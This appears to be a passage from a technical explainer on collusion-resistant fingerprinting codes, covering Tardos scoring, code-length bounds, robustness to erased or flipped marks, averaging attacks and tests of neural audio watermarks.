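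A coalition that knew the biases could write a 1 exactly where it lowers the total. Integrating again, but only over the biases where the sum is negative, gives the size of the effect. Two colluders would cut the growth of their total by half, and three would cut it by almost 90%. With four, the total would fall by about 0.07 per position on average, so a longer code would make them look more innocent.

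Colluders who don't know the biases can only guess them from their own copies. If nine out of ten colluders have a 1 at a position, the bias there is probably high. The calculation with the derivative already accounts for such guesses, because it averages over all the biases that could have produced what the colluders see.

A leak of the biases would not endanger innocent customers, since their average score is zero for any fixed set of biases. But if an innocent customer's codeword leaked, the colluders could write a 1 wherever that customer has a rare 1 and they have one too, and a 0 where the customer has a 0, raising that customer's score. The company therefore has to protect the biases to catch colluders, and the codewords to avoid being tricked into accusing an innocent customer.

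The biases need to stay secret only for a limited time. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) adapts the code to live broadcasts, where a company watches the pirate stream and disconnects each colluder once their score passes the threshold. Its proof requires each bias to remain hidden only until the coalition has chosen its symbol at that position. A company could therefore disclose the biases afterwards to support an accusation, but it would then have to replace the code, because anyone who still held marked copies could use the biases in the next leak.

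### The symmetric score

Škorić and colleagues found that a coalition does best against Tardos's scoring with the all-ones strategy. Each additional 1 adds to the random variation in everyone's score, which makes innocent customers harder to clear. The coalition's average total hardly changes, even though the colluders often match the pirate copy at rare 1s. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, too, writing 1s was the most effective of four strategies and writing 0s the least.

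The tracer meanwhile discards all the evidence in the pirate copy's 0s, although it is arbitrary which version of a symbol the company calls 0. Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, introduced a score that treats the two symbols alike:

| | Pirate copy has 1 | Pirate copy has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has 1 | +√((1 − p)/p) | −√((1 − p)/p) |
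| Customer has 0 | −√(p/(1 − p)) | +√(p/(1 − p)) |

In the five-position example, A's total stays at 4.33 and D's at 1, but B's rises from 1 to 3.5. B and the pirate copy both have a 0 in position 4, where four customers in five have a 1. The original score did not count this match, which is worth 2 points.

An innocent customer's score still averages zero, with a variance of 1 per position. But the coalition's total score grows twice as fast, by about 2/π per position, because shared 0s now count as well as shared 1s. The code length needed is inversely proportional to the square of this growth rate. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, showed that the code can therefore be a quarter as long for large coalitions and slightly more than a quarter as long for small ones.

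The tracer can compute the same ranking even more simply because, as Laarhoven points out, only agreement with the pirate copy matters. The tracer can add 1/√(p(1 − p)) for every match and subtract it for every mismatch. This doubles the differences between customers' totals and shifts every total by the same amount, so the tracer only has to adjust the threshold.

Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues simulated the symmetric version with 25 colluders among a million customers, allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of each kind of error. Their code had 109,585 positions, whereas Tardos's original constants would have required about 1.3 million. The threshold was 2,345 points. A coalition cannot stop its total score from growing, but it can choose how the points are divided among its members. In the simulation, the total reached about 72,000 with either of two strategies. With interleaving, the colluders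 shared the points evenly and many of them passed the threshold. When one scapegoat supplied every symbol, the tracer caught only the scapegoat.

### Two errors with different limits

A company can set separate limits on false and missed accusations, but Tardos's proof links them. The journal version (Tardos 2008) covers codes for coalitions of seven or more, while the 2003 proof needed at least 16. If the chance of accusing a given innocent customer is at most ε/n, the chance of missing the entire coalition is below (ε/n)^(c/4). For the company with c = 10, that is less than one in 10²². The company would take on the overhead of making a catch nearly certain, though it had asked only for protection against false accusations.

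Most companies would want the opposite balance. A false accusation closes an innocent customer's account or leads to a lawsuit, and Škorić and colleagues argue that unless false accusations are extremely rare, every other accusation becomes doubtful. A missed accusation often only delays the catch, because pirates tend to leak again. Blayer and Tassa give the example of a tracer that misses the coalition three times out of four. If each leak gives it an independent chance, the tracer catches somebody after four leaks on average.

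Škorić and colleagues therefore separated the two limits, while keeping Tardos's original one-sided score. They considered missed-accusation rates of 10% to 50%, and a chance between one in a billion and one in 10¹⁵ of accusing any particular innocent customer. For coalitions of ten or more, they could prove the code secure with a constant below 46 in the length formula, down from Tardos's 100. With the limits tied together as in his proof, they could reduce the constant only to about 90.

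They halved the length again by approximating the scores with a bell curve, which brings the constant down to about 2π², or 20, for large coalitions. Together, the two steps make the code roughly five times shorter, so the company would need about 40,000 positions instead of 210,000.

The second halving relies on approximating a sum of many random numbers with a bell curve. This approximation is most reliable near the middle of the curve, but a one-in-a-billion accusation happens far out in the tail. Škorić and colleagues argue that the approximation holds for some realistic code lengths and error rates, but this is not a proof for every case. Laarhoven and de Weger later got most of the saving without the approximation. They proved that, with the symmetric score, a constant of 23.79 is enough for any coalition of two or more, even if the company limits missed accusations as strictly as it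 limits accusations of a single innocent customer.

Real codes may need fewer positions than the proofs require. For a hundred customers, twenty colluders and a 1% limit on each error, Blayer and Tassa could prove security for the one-sided score only with a constant of about 38. In their simulations 6.4 was enough, but they tested only four strategies. Later researchers have tried to narrow the gap by tightening the proofs. *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (2015) gives a shorter proof with a slightly tighter bound on missed accusations, assuming that the strongest coalition treats every position alike.

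A company gains more by tolerating missed accusations when the coalition is small. Laarhoven and de Weger consider a million customers and a one-in-a-thousand limit on the chance of accusing anyone innocent. Against two colluders, loosening the limit on missed accusations from one in a billion to one in two lowers their constant from 23.79 to 10.89, which shortens the code from about 1,970 positions to 900. For large coalitions the gain shrinks towards zero, because the average score of many colluders varies so little that the tracer rarely misses them all by chance.

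Protecting innocent customers more strictly lengthens the code comparatively little, because the length grows only with the logarithm of n/ε. For the company's thousand customers, lowering the risk of a false accusation from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the code about 50% longer.

Tolerating missed accusations is harder to justify when one leak does all the damage. A customer who republishes market reports every month gives the company another chance to identify them, but someone who posts a licensed model's weights online need only do it once. A company that licenses weights therefore has reason to set strict limits on both missed and false accusations, even if that requires a longer code.

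## How long a code must be

Better proofs and better scores have made Tardos's code many times shorter, but its length still grows with c², where c is the size of the coalition. No design can avoid this, because a coalition can always mix its copies so that each position reveals very little about its members.

### Why doubling the coalition quadruples the length

Peikert and colleagues considered c + 1 customers, any c of whom might form the coalition. If all these coalitions have a good chance of producing the same words, then whichever customer the tracer accuses, the other c could have made the copy. This extends the argument about three customers and their majority word to coalitions of any size.

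To produce the same words, the coalition tosses a weighted coin at each position. For ten colluders, the chance of writing a 1 is as follows:

| Members with a 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing a 1 | 0 | 2% | 8% | 18% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

Suppose six of the eleven customers have a 1 at some position. If the one customer outside the coalition has a 0, the coalition sees six 1s and writes a 1 with 68% probability. If that customer has a 1, the coalition sees five 1s and the probability is 50%. To work out who is innocent, the tracer has to tell these two probabilities apart. For a coalition of c customers, one extra 1 never changes the probability by more than about 2/c, and detecting a difference of 2/c takes on the order of c² positions.

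The chances rise slowly at both ends for a similar reason. Where only one of the eleven customers has a 1, a 1 in the pirate copy proves that customer guilty. If the colluders used interleaving, the chance of copying that 1 would be 1/10, so a company could expect to catch somebody with only a dozen or so such positions. The weighted coin lowers the chance to 1/50. In general, it lowers the chance from 1/c to about 2/c², so the company again needs on the order of c² positions.

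The required code length grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error limit, because each position multiplies the chance of confusing guilty and innocent customers by roughly 1 − k/c², for some constant k. After L positions the chance is about e^(−kL/c²), so getting it below ε takes a length on the order of c² log(1/ε).

Peikert and colleagues proved this lower bound only for extremely small error limits. At each position, the customers' codewords form a pattern of 0s and 1s. The more different patterns occur across the code, the smaller the error limit has to be, and eleven customers can form 2,048 patterns. Tardos independently proved a more general bound that holds for reasonable error probabilities, so his own code is within a constant factor of the shortest possible. Even with more than two symbols, the required length still grows with the square of the coalition's size if the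 coalition may write any symbol where its copies differ.

### A game over information

To find the constant as well, researchers treated fingerprinting as a game. Amiri (2010), in *Fingerprinting Codes*, a thesis based partly on work with Tardos, calls the players David and Paula. David, the distributor, chooses the bias of a position. Paula, the pirate, chooses a strategy that obeys the marking assumption. She then pays David the amount of information, in bits, that the pirate copy's symbol reveals about the colluders' symbols. This amount is the *mutual information*

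I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where X stands for the colluders' symbols and Y for the pirate copy's symbol. H(Y) measures how unpredictable Y is, and H(Y|X) how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows X.

With two colluders, David's best bias is 1/2 and Paula's best strategy is to toss a fair coin wherever the copies differ. The pirate copy's symbol is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(Y) is one bit. The colluders' symbols agree in half of the positions, and there they determine the pirate copy's symbol. In the other half it is a coin toss even to someone who knows both colluders' symbols, so H(Y|X) is half a bit. Paula loses the difference between H(Y) and H(Y|X), which is half a bit.

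Picking one customer out of a million takes about 20 bits, and picking two takes about 40. At half a bit per position, the company therefore needs about 80 positions. For c colluders among n customers, and a game with a value of V bits per position, the length is about c log₂(n)/V.

Researchers often describe a code by its *rate*, log₂(n)/L, which is the number of bits of customer identity per position. The *capacity* is the highest rate at which both kinds of error can still fall to zero as the code gets longer. It equals V/c, or 1/4 for two colluders. Amiri solved the game numerically for up to seven. In this table, the two columns of lengths apply to a million customers:

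| Colluders | Company's best biases | Best rate | Length at that rate | 2c² ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 80 | 111 |
| 3 | 0.26 and 0.74 | 0.0975 | 204 | 249 |
| 5 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.0338 | 590 | 691 |
| 7 | 0.13, 0.5 and 0.87 | 0.0168 | 1,186 | 1,354 |

The last column comes from Huang and Moulin, who showed that the capacity approaches 1/(2c² ln 2) for large coalitions. Dividing log₂ n by this capacity gives a length of 2c² ln n. The formula overestimates the length for small coalitions, by about 40% for two colluders and 14% for seven. Neither column includes the extra positions a company needs to meet a particular error limit.

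As the coalition grows, the company's best biases spread out towards the arcsine distribution that Tardos chose, and the coalition's best strategy approaches interleaving. Huang and Moulin explain both by how well the coalition can guess the secret bias. If z of the c colluders have a 1, their best estimate of the bias is z/c, which is also the probability that interleaving writes a 1. A large coalition that interleaves reveals almost the same amount of information at every bias, so the company gains almost nothing by choosing its biases differently. Statisticians use the arcsine distribution to make a coin's bias as hard as possible to estimate from a few tosses.

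Their proof that the two strategies are optimal assumes that the coalition's chance of writing a 1 varies smoothly with the share of members who hold a 1. Without this assumption, their upper and lower bounds on the capacity still differ by a factor of about five. Amiri proved that the company can reach the asymptotic rate without the assumption.

If the tracer uses the best available method, a large coalition that interleaves its copies without comparing them does almost as well as one that studies every difference. Making marks hard to see in a comparison therefore gives a developer little protection against many colluders.

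Cruder strategies are much easier to trace if the tracer knows about them. For ten colluders among a million customers, the large-coalition formulas in Laarhoven's *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) give about 290 positions against all-ones, 430 against majority, 1,150 against coin flip and 2,760 against interleaving. Laarhoven points out that tracing all-ones is the same problem as finding infected people by testing pooled samples, where a pool tests positive if it contains anyone infected. Testers need comparatively few pools because this rule is fixed, rather than chosen to mislead them.

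Secret biases let the company use a much shorter code. If it used the same bias of 1/2 everywhere, the capacity would fall to 1/(c·2ᶜ⁻¹), according to Huang and Moulin. Against ten colluders, the company would then need about 102,000 positions instead of 2,760. Furon and Pérez-Freire found that tracing remains possible in theory even if the colluders know every bias, because they always give away some information.

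### From 100 to 2

Blayer and Tassa cut Tardos's constant of 100 by a factor of about four by replacing numbers he had chosen arbitrarily with better ones. Skoric and colleagues used the symmetric score to reach a constant of about π², or 9.9, although Amiri objects that they did not mathematically justify a simplifying assumption.

A rough calculation shows where the symmetric score leads for large coalitions. The colluders' total grows by about 2/π per position, so each member's average share after L positions is 2L/(πc). An innocent customer's score has a standard deviation of √L. If it follows a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds a threshold T is at most about e^(−T²/2L). To bring that down to ε/n, the tracer sets T to √(2L ln(n/ε)). The average colluder reaches this threshold when

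L = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε).

The constant is now about 4.93. Tardos's way of scoring cannot reach the optimum of 2, however long the code.

Laarhoven instead builds the score from the interleaving attack. Take ten colluders and a position with bias 0.1. If a colluder has a 1 there, the pirate copy has a 1 with probability 0.19: one time in ten the coalition copies this member's symbol, and otherwise it copies a symbol that is 1 with probability 0.1. If the customer is innocent, the probability is just 0.1. A match on a 1 is thus 1.9 times as likely for a colluder, and the customer's score rises by the logarithm of 1.9, or 0.64. In general:

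| | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Both have a 1 | ln(1 + (1 − p)/(cp)) |
| Both have a 0 | ln(1 + p/(c(1 − p))) |
| The symbols differ | ln(1 − 1/c) |

Although the score assumes interleaving, Laarhoven showed that the code length it requires is asymptotically 2c² ln n against any strategy that obeys the marking assumption. The score also makes Tardos's cutoff unnecessary. At a position with a bias of one in a hundred million, a match on a 1 adds 10,000 points to Tardos's score but only about 16 to this one. That is as much as about 170 matches add at positions with a bias of 1/2, but it is not enough on its own to convict anyone.

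The shorter code comes with a weaker guarantee. Under Tardos's scoring, an innocent customer's average score is zero whatever the coalition does, so the company can fix its threshold in advance. Under Laarhoven's scoring, the average and spread depend on the coalition's strategy, so the company has to estimate them from the pirate copy and rescale the scores. Laarhoven left open how to prove limits on the errors when the strategy is unknown. A company that must defend an accusation in court may prefer a longer code with a proven limit on errors.

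### Scoring customers alone or in groups

All the scores so far are for *simple decoders*, which judge each customer separately, so their work grows in proportion to n. For a million customers and 2,760 positions, the tracer adds up fewer than three billion numbers, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

A *joint decoder* scores groups of c customers together, so it can use evidence that no individual codeword contains. But a million customers form about 500 billion pairs and about 3 × 10⁵³ groups of ten, and the latter is far too many for any computer to check.

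The extra work of joint decoding is worthwhile only against small coalitions. With two colluders and a million customers, Huang and Moulin's bound implies that a simple decoder needs at least 106 positions and a joint decoder at least 80. This advantage disappears as coalitions grow, and both decoders then need about 2c² ln n positions for c colluders among n customers.

Amiri developed a family of codes that trade length against tracing time. The company picks a number k between 1 and c. A higher k allows a shorter code, but the tracer's running time grows roughly as nᵏ. For two colluders, Amiri reached the best rate with tracing that takes roughly linear time. The tracer first sorts customers by how many positions in their codewords differ from the pirate copy. If one customer is close enough, the tracer accuses that customer. Otherwise, it examines only selected pairs of customers.

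Joint decoders can also implicate innocent customers. Laarhoven expects a group's score to be roughly proportional to the number of colluders in it, so nine colluders and one innocent customer would score about 90% as high as the full coalition of ten. Laarhoven could not prove that such mixed groups stay below the threshold. Amiri's tracer searches each suspicious group for a smallest subset that accounts for enough of the information, and accuses only that subset's members.

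Huang and Moulin's results imply that if all members of a coalition contribute equally, the capacity for catching all of them equals the capacity for catching one.

### Lengths for a million customers

This table compares the formulas for n = 1,000,000 and a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of accusing anyone innocent:

| Colluders | Tardos's original code (100) | Symmetric score, proved (23.79) | Symmetric score, large coalitions (π²/2) | Asymptotic optimum (2) |
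|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,600 | 550 | 110 |
| 10 | 276,000 | 66,000 | 13,600 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 27.6 million | 6.6 million | 1.36 million | 276,000 |

Tardos's proof doesn't cover coalitions of two, so the first entry only illustrates the formula. The constant 23.79 comes from Laarhoven and de Weger. At seven hidden symbols per minute, a code of optimal length for ten colluders would need between six and seven hours of film instead of hundreds.

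The optimum column understates the required length because it leaves out the error limit. It multiplies by ln n, which is 13.8 here, while the other columns multiply by ln(n/ε), which is 27.6. The difference would hardly matter with a huge number of customers and a fixed error limit, but with these numbers it doubles the length. Laarhoven also gives a formula that includes both kinds of error and assumes that the coalition interleaves. For ten colluders, it gives about 7,400 positions if the company accepts missing the coalition half the time, and about 22,800 if the chance of missing it must also be no more than one in a million.

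Developers often know how many positions are available and want to know how many colluders a code of that length can withstand. With 10,000 positions and a million customers, the asymptotic optimum corresponds to 19 colluders, but the proved constant of 23.79 covers only three.

### How large coalitions get

There is little evidence on how many copies real attackers pool. Peikert and colleagues based their figure of 100 or more on a judgement about what file-sharing services made possible, not on a count of actual colluders. Reviewers of an unreleased film are few and known by name, but anyone may be able to open accounts with an online service.

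In February 2026, Anthropic issued a statement about distillation campaigns run through many fraudulent accounts. In distillation, someone trains a model on another model's answers. If a campaign used 24,000 accounts and each had its own codeword, the optimal code length for a million customers would be about 16 billion positions, all of which would have to survive in whatever the tracer examined. The marking assumption also may not apply at all, because a distilled model, unlike a spliced film, learns from the marked answers without having to reproduce them.

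A developer can reduce c without lengthening the code by giving the same codeword to accounts that seem to belong together, such as those that share a payment card. A thousand accounts with one codeword count as one copy. The tracer would then identify the group instead of a single account, and a mistake in the grouping could put an innocent customer under suspicion.

The company also has to choose its biases without knowing how many copies an attacker will hold. Furon and Pérez-Freire warn that the best biases for one coalition size can become unreliable against a larger one. They found that the arcsine distribution, though not optimal for any size, does reasonably well for all of them.

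### Changing the marks during a leak

A tracer who can watch a leak as it happens has more options. In the simplest case, one subscriber rebroadcasts a live programme. The company splits its million subscribers into two halves, sends each half a different version of the next segment, and sees which version the pirate shows. It then splits the half that received that version, and repeats the process until only one subscriber is left after 20 segments. If the pirate can only show versions they received, there is no risk of accusing anyone else.

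Amos Fiat and Tamir Tassa extended this idea to coalitions. Their tracer keeps several groups of suspects, each known to contain at least one colluder. It splits every group in two, sends each half its own version, and sends one more version to the general pool of remaining subscribers. If the pirate shows the version sent to one half of a group, that half must contain a colluder, and the other half rejoins the pool. If the pirate shows the pool's version, the pool becomes a new group of suspects. When a half that must contain a colluder has only one subscriber, the company disconnects that subscriber.

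For ten colluders among a million subscribers, this takes at most about 210 segments, because the number of segments grows with c log n rather than c². But the company may have to prepare up to 2c + 1 versions of a segment, which is 21 in this case. The method also assumes that the coalition cannot produce a version that none of its members received.

If each segment has only two versions, the company can use the dynamic version of Tardos's code by Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues. The length still grows with c², but the tracer can catch the whole coalition. At the threshold of 2,345 points from their simulation, 25 colluders can accumulate a total of about 59,000 points before the company has disconnected them all. Together they gain 2/π points per position, so they should reach that total after roughly 92,000 positions, and the simulated code has 109,585. A scapegoat can no longer protect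 the others, because another colluder has to supply the symbols once the scapegoat loses access.

This works only if the tracer sees the leak soon enough to act on it. A company that sells weekly reports might, but one that has handed over a model's weights cannot change the marks in that copy. Attackers can also replace closed accounts with new ones, whose scores start at zero. In that case, c has to include every account they use over the whole period.

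Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman's *interactive fingerprinting codes* allow the coalition to adapt too. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. In each round, every user has one bit, and the coalition sees its members' bits and answers with a single bit. The tracer may then accuse users, who receive no further bits. If the coalition keeps its answers consistent with the marking assumption, it loses members until it lacks the information to continue. The number of rounds is again on the order of c².

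These codes allow too many false accusations for a company that wants to close accounts. Wang and colleagues use a version with 20,000 users and a coalition of ten. It guarantees that, with a probability of more than two thirds, the coalition gives at least one inconsistent answer and the tracer accuses no more than nine innocent users, which is almost as many as there are colluders.

Wang and colleagues use the codes to prove a limit in quantum physics. They treat a method that predicts measurements from c copies of a quantum system as a coalition of size c. Predicting n measurements on a system of n quantum bits takes on the order of √n copies if each measurement may depend on earlier answers, but only about log n if the measurements are fixed in advance. Their proof relies on the c² length of the existing codes and does not change the bounds for tracing.

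## When marks are erased, averaged or rewritten

All the code lengths so far depend on the marking assumption, under which a mark survives wherever the coalition's copies agree. But someone who leaks a market report can publish only a fifth of it, which removes four fifths of the marks, including marks that comparing copies would never have revealed.

Missing marks don't help the coalition at positions where its copies differed, because any symbol the tracer fills in there is still feasible. But where the copies agreed, the tracer may fill in a symbol that no colluder had, and then the proofs no longer apply.

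Tardos's code is especially sensitive to this because the colluders' total score grows only from symbols they share. If ten colluders could erase exactly the positions where their copies agree, about 35% of the code, their total would stay near zero on average, however long the code is. A larger coalition would need to erase a smaller share.

Colluders who can't see the shared marks can't target them as precisely. If they cut or damage parts at random, the tracer can ignore the missing positions and treat the rest as a shorter Tardos code. For ten colluders among a million customers, the surviving code needs about 13,600 positions by the bell-curve estimate. A company that expects to lose half of its marks would hide 27,200, and one that expects to lose nine tenths would hide 136,000. But a guarantee also has to cover colluders who find out where the marks are.

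### Codes that tolerate erasures

Erasures are a practical problem in pay television. *Traitor Tracing with Constant Size Ciphertext* (Boneh and Naor, 2008) uses fingerprinting codes to trace a pirate decoder to one of the secret keys inside it. Each subscriber's key has a part for every position of the code. Pirates can leave out some parts, which makes the decoder fail sometimes but prevents the tracer from learning anything about those positions.

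Under the general definition of a robust code given by Cohen and colleagues, the tracer must name at least one member of the coalition and nobody else, except with negligible probability. The coalition sees its own codewords in full, including the positions where they agree. It picks any feasible word and erases up to a share δ of the symbols, in positions of its choice. The remaining symbols must obey the marking assumption, so the coalition may erase a shared 1 but may not turn it into a 0.

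Tardos's code does not meet this definition. Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery (2010), in *Robust fingerprinting codes*, adapted it so that it does. For c colluders among n customers, Cohen and colleagues give the length of the adapted code as on the order of

λ (c log c)² log n / (1 − δ),

where λ is the security setting that controls the error. Compared with no erasures, the code has to be twice as long if the coalition can erase half of the symbols (δ = 0.5) and ten times as long if it can erase 90% (δ = 0.9). No code can avoid this factor. Colluders can always erase 90% of the symbols at random, and the remaining tenth must then be enough to trace them.

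When colluders can choose what to erase, the additional log c in the formula makes the code longer. Going from ten colluders to twenty makes it almost seven times as long, compared with four times for Tardos's code. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the formula leaves out very large constants. A developer can use it to see how the length changes with δ or c, but not to work out whether the code would fit into a report. They still use robust codes for text, because a leaked passage may be too short to carry every symbol.

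### Flipped symbols

Flipping a symbol does about twice as much damage as erasing it, because the tracer can see the gap left by an erasure, while a flipped symbol is false evidence. Under the symmetric version of Tardos's score, a symbol that the colluders share normally raises their total. Erasing it leaves the total unchanged, and flipping it lowers the total by as much as it would have risen.

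No code can trace a coalition that can break the marking assumption in half of all positions. Such a coalition could ignore its copies and choose every symbol by coin toss. The result would contain no information about the colluders, and it would contradict a symbol they share only half the time.

An ordinary Tardos code fails well before the share β of flipped positions reaches one half. Attackers who set every bit by coin toss can't be traced, because their output doesn't depend on their copies. Ten copies agree in only 35% of the code's positions, so the tosses would break the marking assumption, that attackers keep any bit on which all their copies agree, in fewer than 18% of positions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, report that an earlier modified code could tolerate flips in one position out of 75, and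 prove that tracing is possible for any β below one half.

The code includes decoys, positions where every customer has the same symbol. If β is small, about three quarters of all positions are decoys. The colluders cannot tell a decoy from an ordinary position where their copies agree. For a coalition of ten, roughly nine out of ten positions where the copies agree are decoys, so most of the colluders' flips are wasted. To flip every ordinary position where their copies agree, they would have to flip about four fifths of the code, which is more than β allows.

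Decoys say nothing about who leaked the copy, so they make the code longer. The length grows with 1/(½ − β)⁴. This table shows how the two kinds of damage affect the length, in each case compared with the same code without damage:

| Share of positions damaged | If erased, length multiplied by | If flipped, length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 16 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 625 |
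| 50% | 2 | no code works |
| 90% | 10 | no code works |

The figures for flips describe Steinke and Ullman's construction, and a better code might need fewer positions. Their construction also has large constants. For a thousand customers, ten colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of accusing anyone innocent, their settings give about 900 million positions even with almost no flips, compared with 210,000 for Tardos's original code. They were studying how fast the length grows, so a version tuned for practical use would presumably be far shorter.

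As with Tardos's original scoring, erasing or flipping marks does not put innocent customers at greater risk, because Steinke and Ullman's limit on false accusations holds whatever the colluders write. If the colluders do too much damage, the tracer names no one.

### When colluders average their copies

Recordings and pictures are lists of numbers, so colluders can average their copies number by number instead of choosing between symbols. Licensees can do the same with a model's weights. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (Jiang, Wen and Cheng, 2025) explains that averaging is attractive because each colluder takes the same risk and the average can be closer to the unmarked original than any of the marked copies.

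In their model, the company has a faint, noise-like pattern for each position of the code. A customer's copy contains the patterns for the positions where the codeword has a 1. The patterns don't interfere with each other, so a tracer who subtracts the original recording can measure the strength of each one. If a coalition averages c copies with codewords x¹, …, xᶜ, the strength at position i is

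yᵢ = (x¹ᵢ + x²ᵢ + … + xᶜᵢ) / c.

The tracer thus learns what share of the colluders have a 1, which is much more than a single 0 or 1. Customers A, B and D from the earlier example hold 011010, 001110 and 110100. Any two of them can produce the same word by choosing symbols, but when they average, each pair leaves a different result:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
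| A and B | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| B and D | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Frameproof codes can trace colluders who average their copies, although researchers had widely assumed that these codes could only protect innocent customers. In the thousand-position code where each customer has a single 1, two colluders could hide by writing 0 at both their positions. If they average their copies instead, both positions show up at half strength and identify them.

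Trappe, Wu and colleagues (2003), in *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, proposed codes in which every group of customers up to a certain size leaves a unique combination. Jiang and colleagues found that a code can work with less structure if the tracer identifies the colluders a few at a time. They illustrate this with five customers and at most three colluders:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
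| Customer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Customer 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked copy | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ |

1. The thirds show that there are three colluders.
2. Position 1 has a strength of 0, so no colluder has a 1 there. This clears customer 4.
3. Of the remaining four, only customer 3 has a 1 in position 4, where the strength is ⅓. Customer 3 is guilty.
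4. The tracer subtracts customer 3's contribution. The average of the other two colluders' codewords must be 0, 1, ½, 0.
5. Both of them have a 1 in position 2, which clears customer 5 and leaves customers 1 and 2.

For this to work, every possible coalition must have a member who differs at some position from everyone else still under suspicion. Once that member is removed, the same must be true of the smaller coalition that remains. This requirement is weaker than the one for frameproof codes, so a code can serve more customers. For coalitions of ten and very large alphabets, a frameproof code can use about 10% of its capacity to tell customers apart, while Jiang and colleagues cite a family of codes that can use at least 53% and still works with their method. Recordings need binary codes, so the company would have to convert these larger alphabets to binary, which lengthens the code.

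The method identifies every colluder without error, but only if they all contribute equally, number no more than the code allows, and add no noise. *Complete traceability multimedia fingerprinting codes resistant to averaging attack and adversarial noise* (Vorobyev, 2022) studies coalitions that average their copies and also add noise. For large coalitions and little noise, the shortest code that can trace c colluders among n customers has between 2c log₂n / log₂c and 6c log₂n / log₂c positions. For a hundred colluders among a million customers, this is roughly 600 to 1,800 positions, compared with 276,000 for the shortest code when colluders choose symbols instead of averaging.

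Vorobyev's result proves only that short codes exist. Vorobyev draws the code at random and gives no efficient method for building one or for tracing with it. Equal averaging is also a strong assumption, since colluders can mix their copies in unequal proportions. Vorobyev reports an earlier proof that no code can identify every colluder if they may use any proportions and add noise, because someone who contributes a tiny amount leaves a trace weaker than the noise. Vorobyev leaves open whether a code could find everyone whose contribution exceeds some minimum.

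### A test on five audio watermarks

Modern audio watermarks typically use neural networks to embed a user number, or payload, and to read it back. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, tested five such systems against averaging. They used 300 ten-second speech recordings from 100 speakers and gave each colluder a copy with a different payload. The decoder read every copy correctly before averaging. They counted a trace as failed if the decoder read a payload from the averaged copy that belonged to none of the colluders.

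| System | Payload | Failed traces, two copies | Failed traces, eight copies | Chosen non-member named, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | 99.0% | 100.0% | 43.6% |
| WavMark | 16 bits | 96.7% | 99.3% | 54.4% |
| TimbreWM | 10 bits | 87.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| VoiceMark | 16 bits | 93.7% | 98.7% | 0.6% |
| WMCodec | 16 bits | 99.7% | 99.7% | 1.3% |

Sound quality dropped only slightly on automatic measures. With five copies, the average failure rate also stayed above 96% when the researchers shifted one copy by up to 50 milliseconds or compressed the copies before averaging.

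These results are little evidence about collusion-secure codes, because none of the systems used one. Two random 16-bit payloads differ in about eight bits. If a mixture takes each of those bits from one copy or the other at random, there are 256 possible results, and only two belong to colluders. Liu and colleagues calculate that such random mixing would make 97.9% of traces fail with 16 bits and 89.1% with 10 bits, which is close to what they measured. Bare user numbers failed here for the same reason they failed for accounts 5, 6 and 12.

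The usefulness of a collusion-resistant code depends on whether the bits shared by the copies survive mixing. Liu and colleagues mixed pairs of copies whose payloads differed in a single bit. AudioSeal returned one of the two original payloads in 299 of 300 trials, so it almost always preserved the shared bits. VoiceMark often returned neither payload when the two copies had similar weight, which means some of the shared bits had flipped. A code on top of VoiceMark would therefore have to tolerate flips as well as collusion.

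The marking assumption looks more plausible for AudioSeal, at least with two copies. A code of 2,600 positions has been proved long enough for two colluders among a million customers. If AudioSeal could carry 16 new bits every ten seconds, that code would take about 27 minutes of speech. Nobody in this study tested AudioSeal with such a code.

A failed trace is less likely to name an innocent customer when most possible payloads are unassigned. If a company has assigned a thousand of the 65,536 possible 16-bit payloads at random, a random wrong payload belongs to a customer only about 1.5% of the time. With 10 bits there are only 1,024 payloads, so nearly every wrong one belongs to an innocent customer. At TimbreWM's failure rate for two copies, the company would then name an innocent customer in about 86% of cases, if wrong payloads were spread evenly.

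The last column of the table covers deliberate framing, in which the attackers tried to make the decoder return the payload of a victim they had chosen in advance. In this test, they also knew the payloads of the coalition and of possible victims. They succeeded in 92.3% of attempts against TimbreWM, but in only about 1% against VoiceMark and WMCodec, whose decoders respond less predictably to mixtures. The researchers picked the ten most promising victims in each trial, so these rates don't apply to an arbitrary customer. Still, they are a good reason to keep payloads secret.

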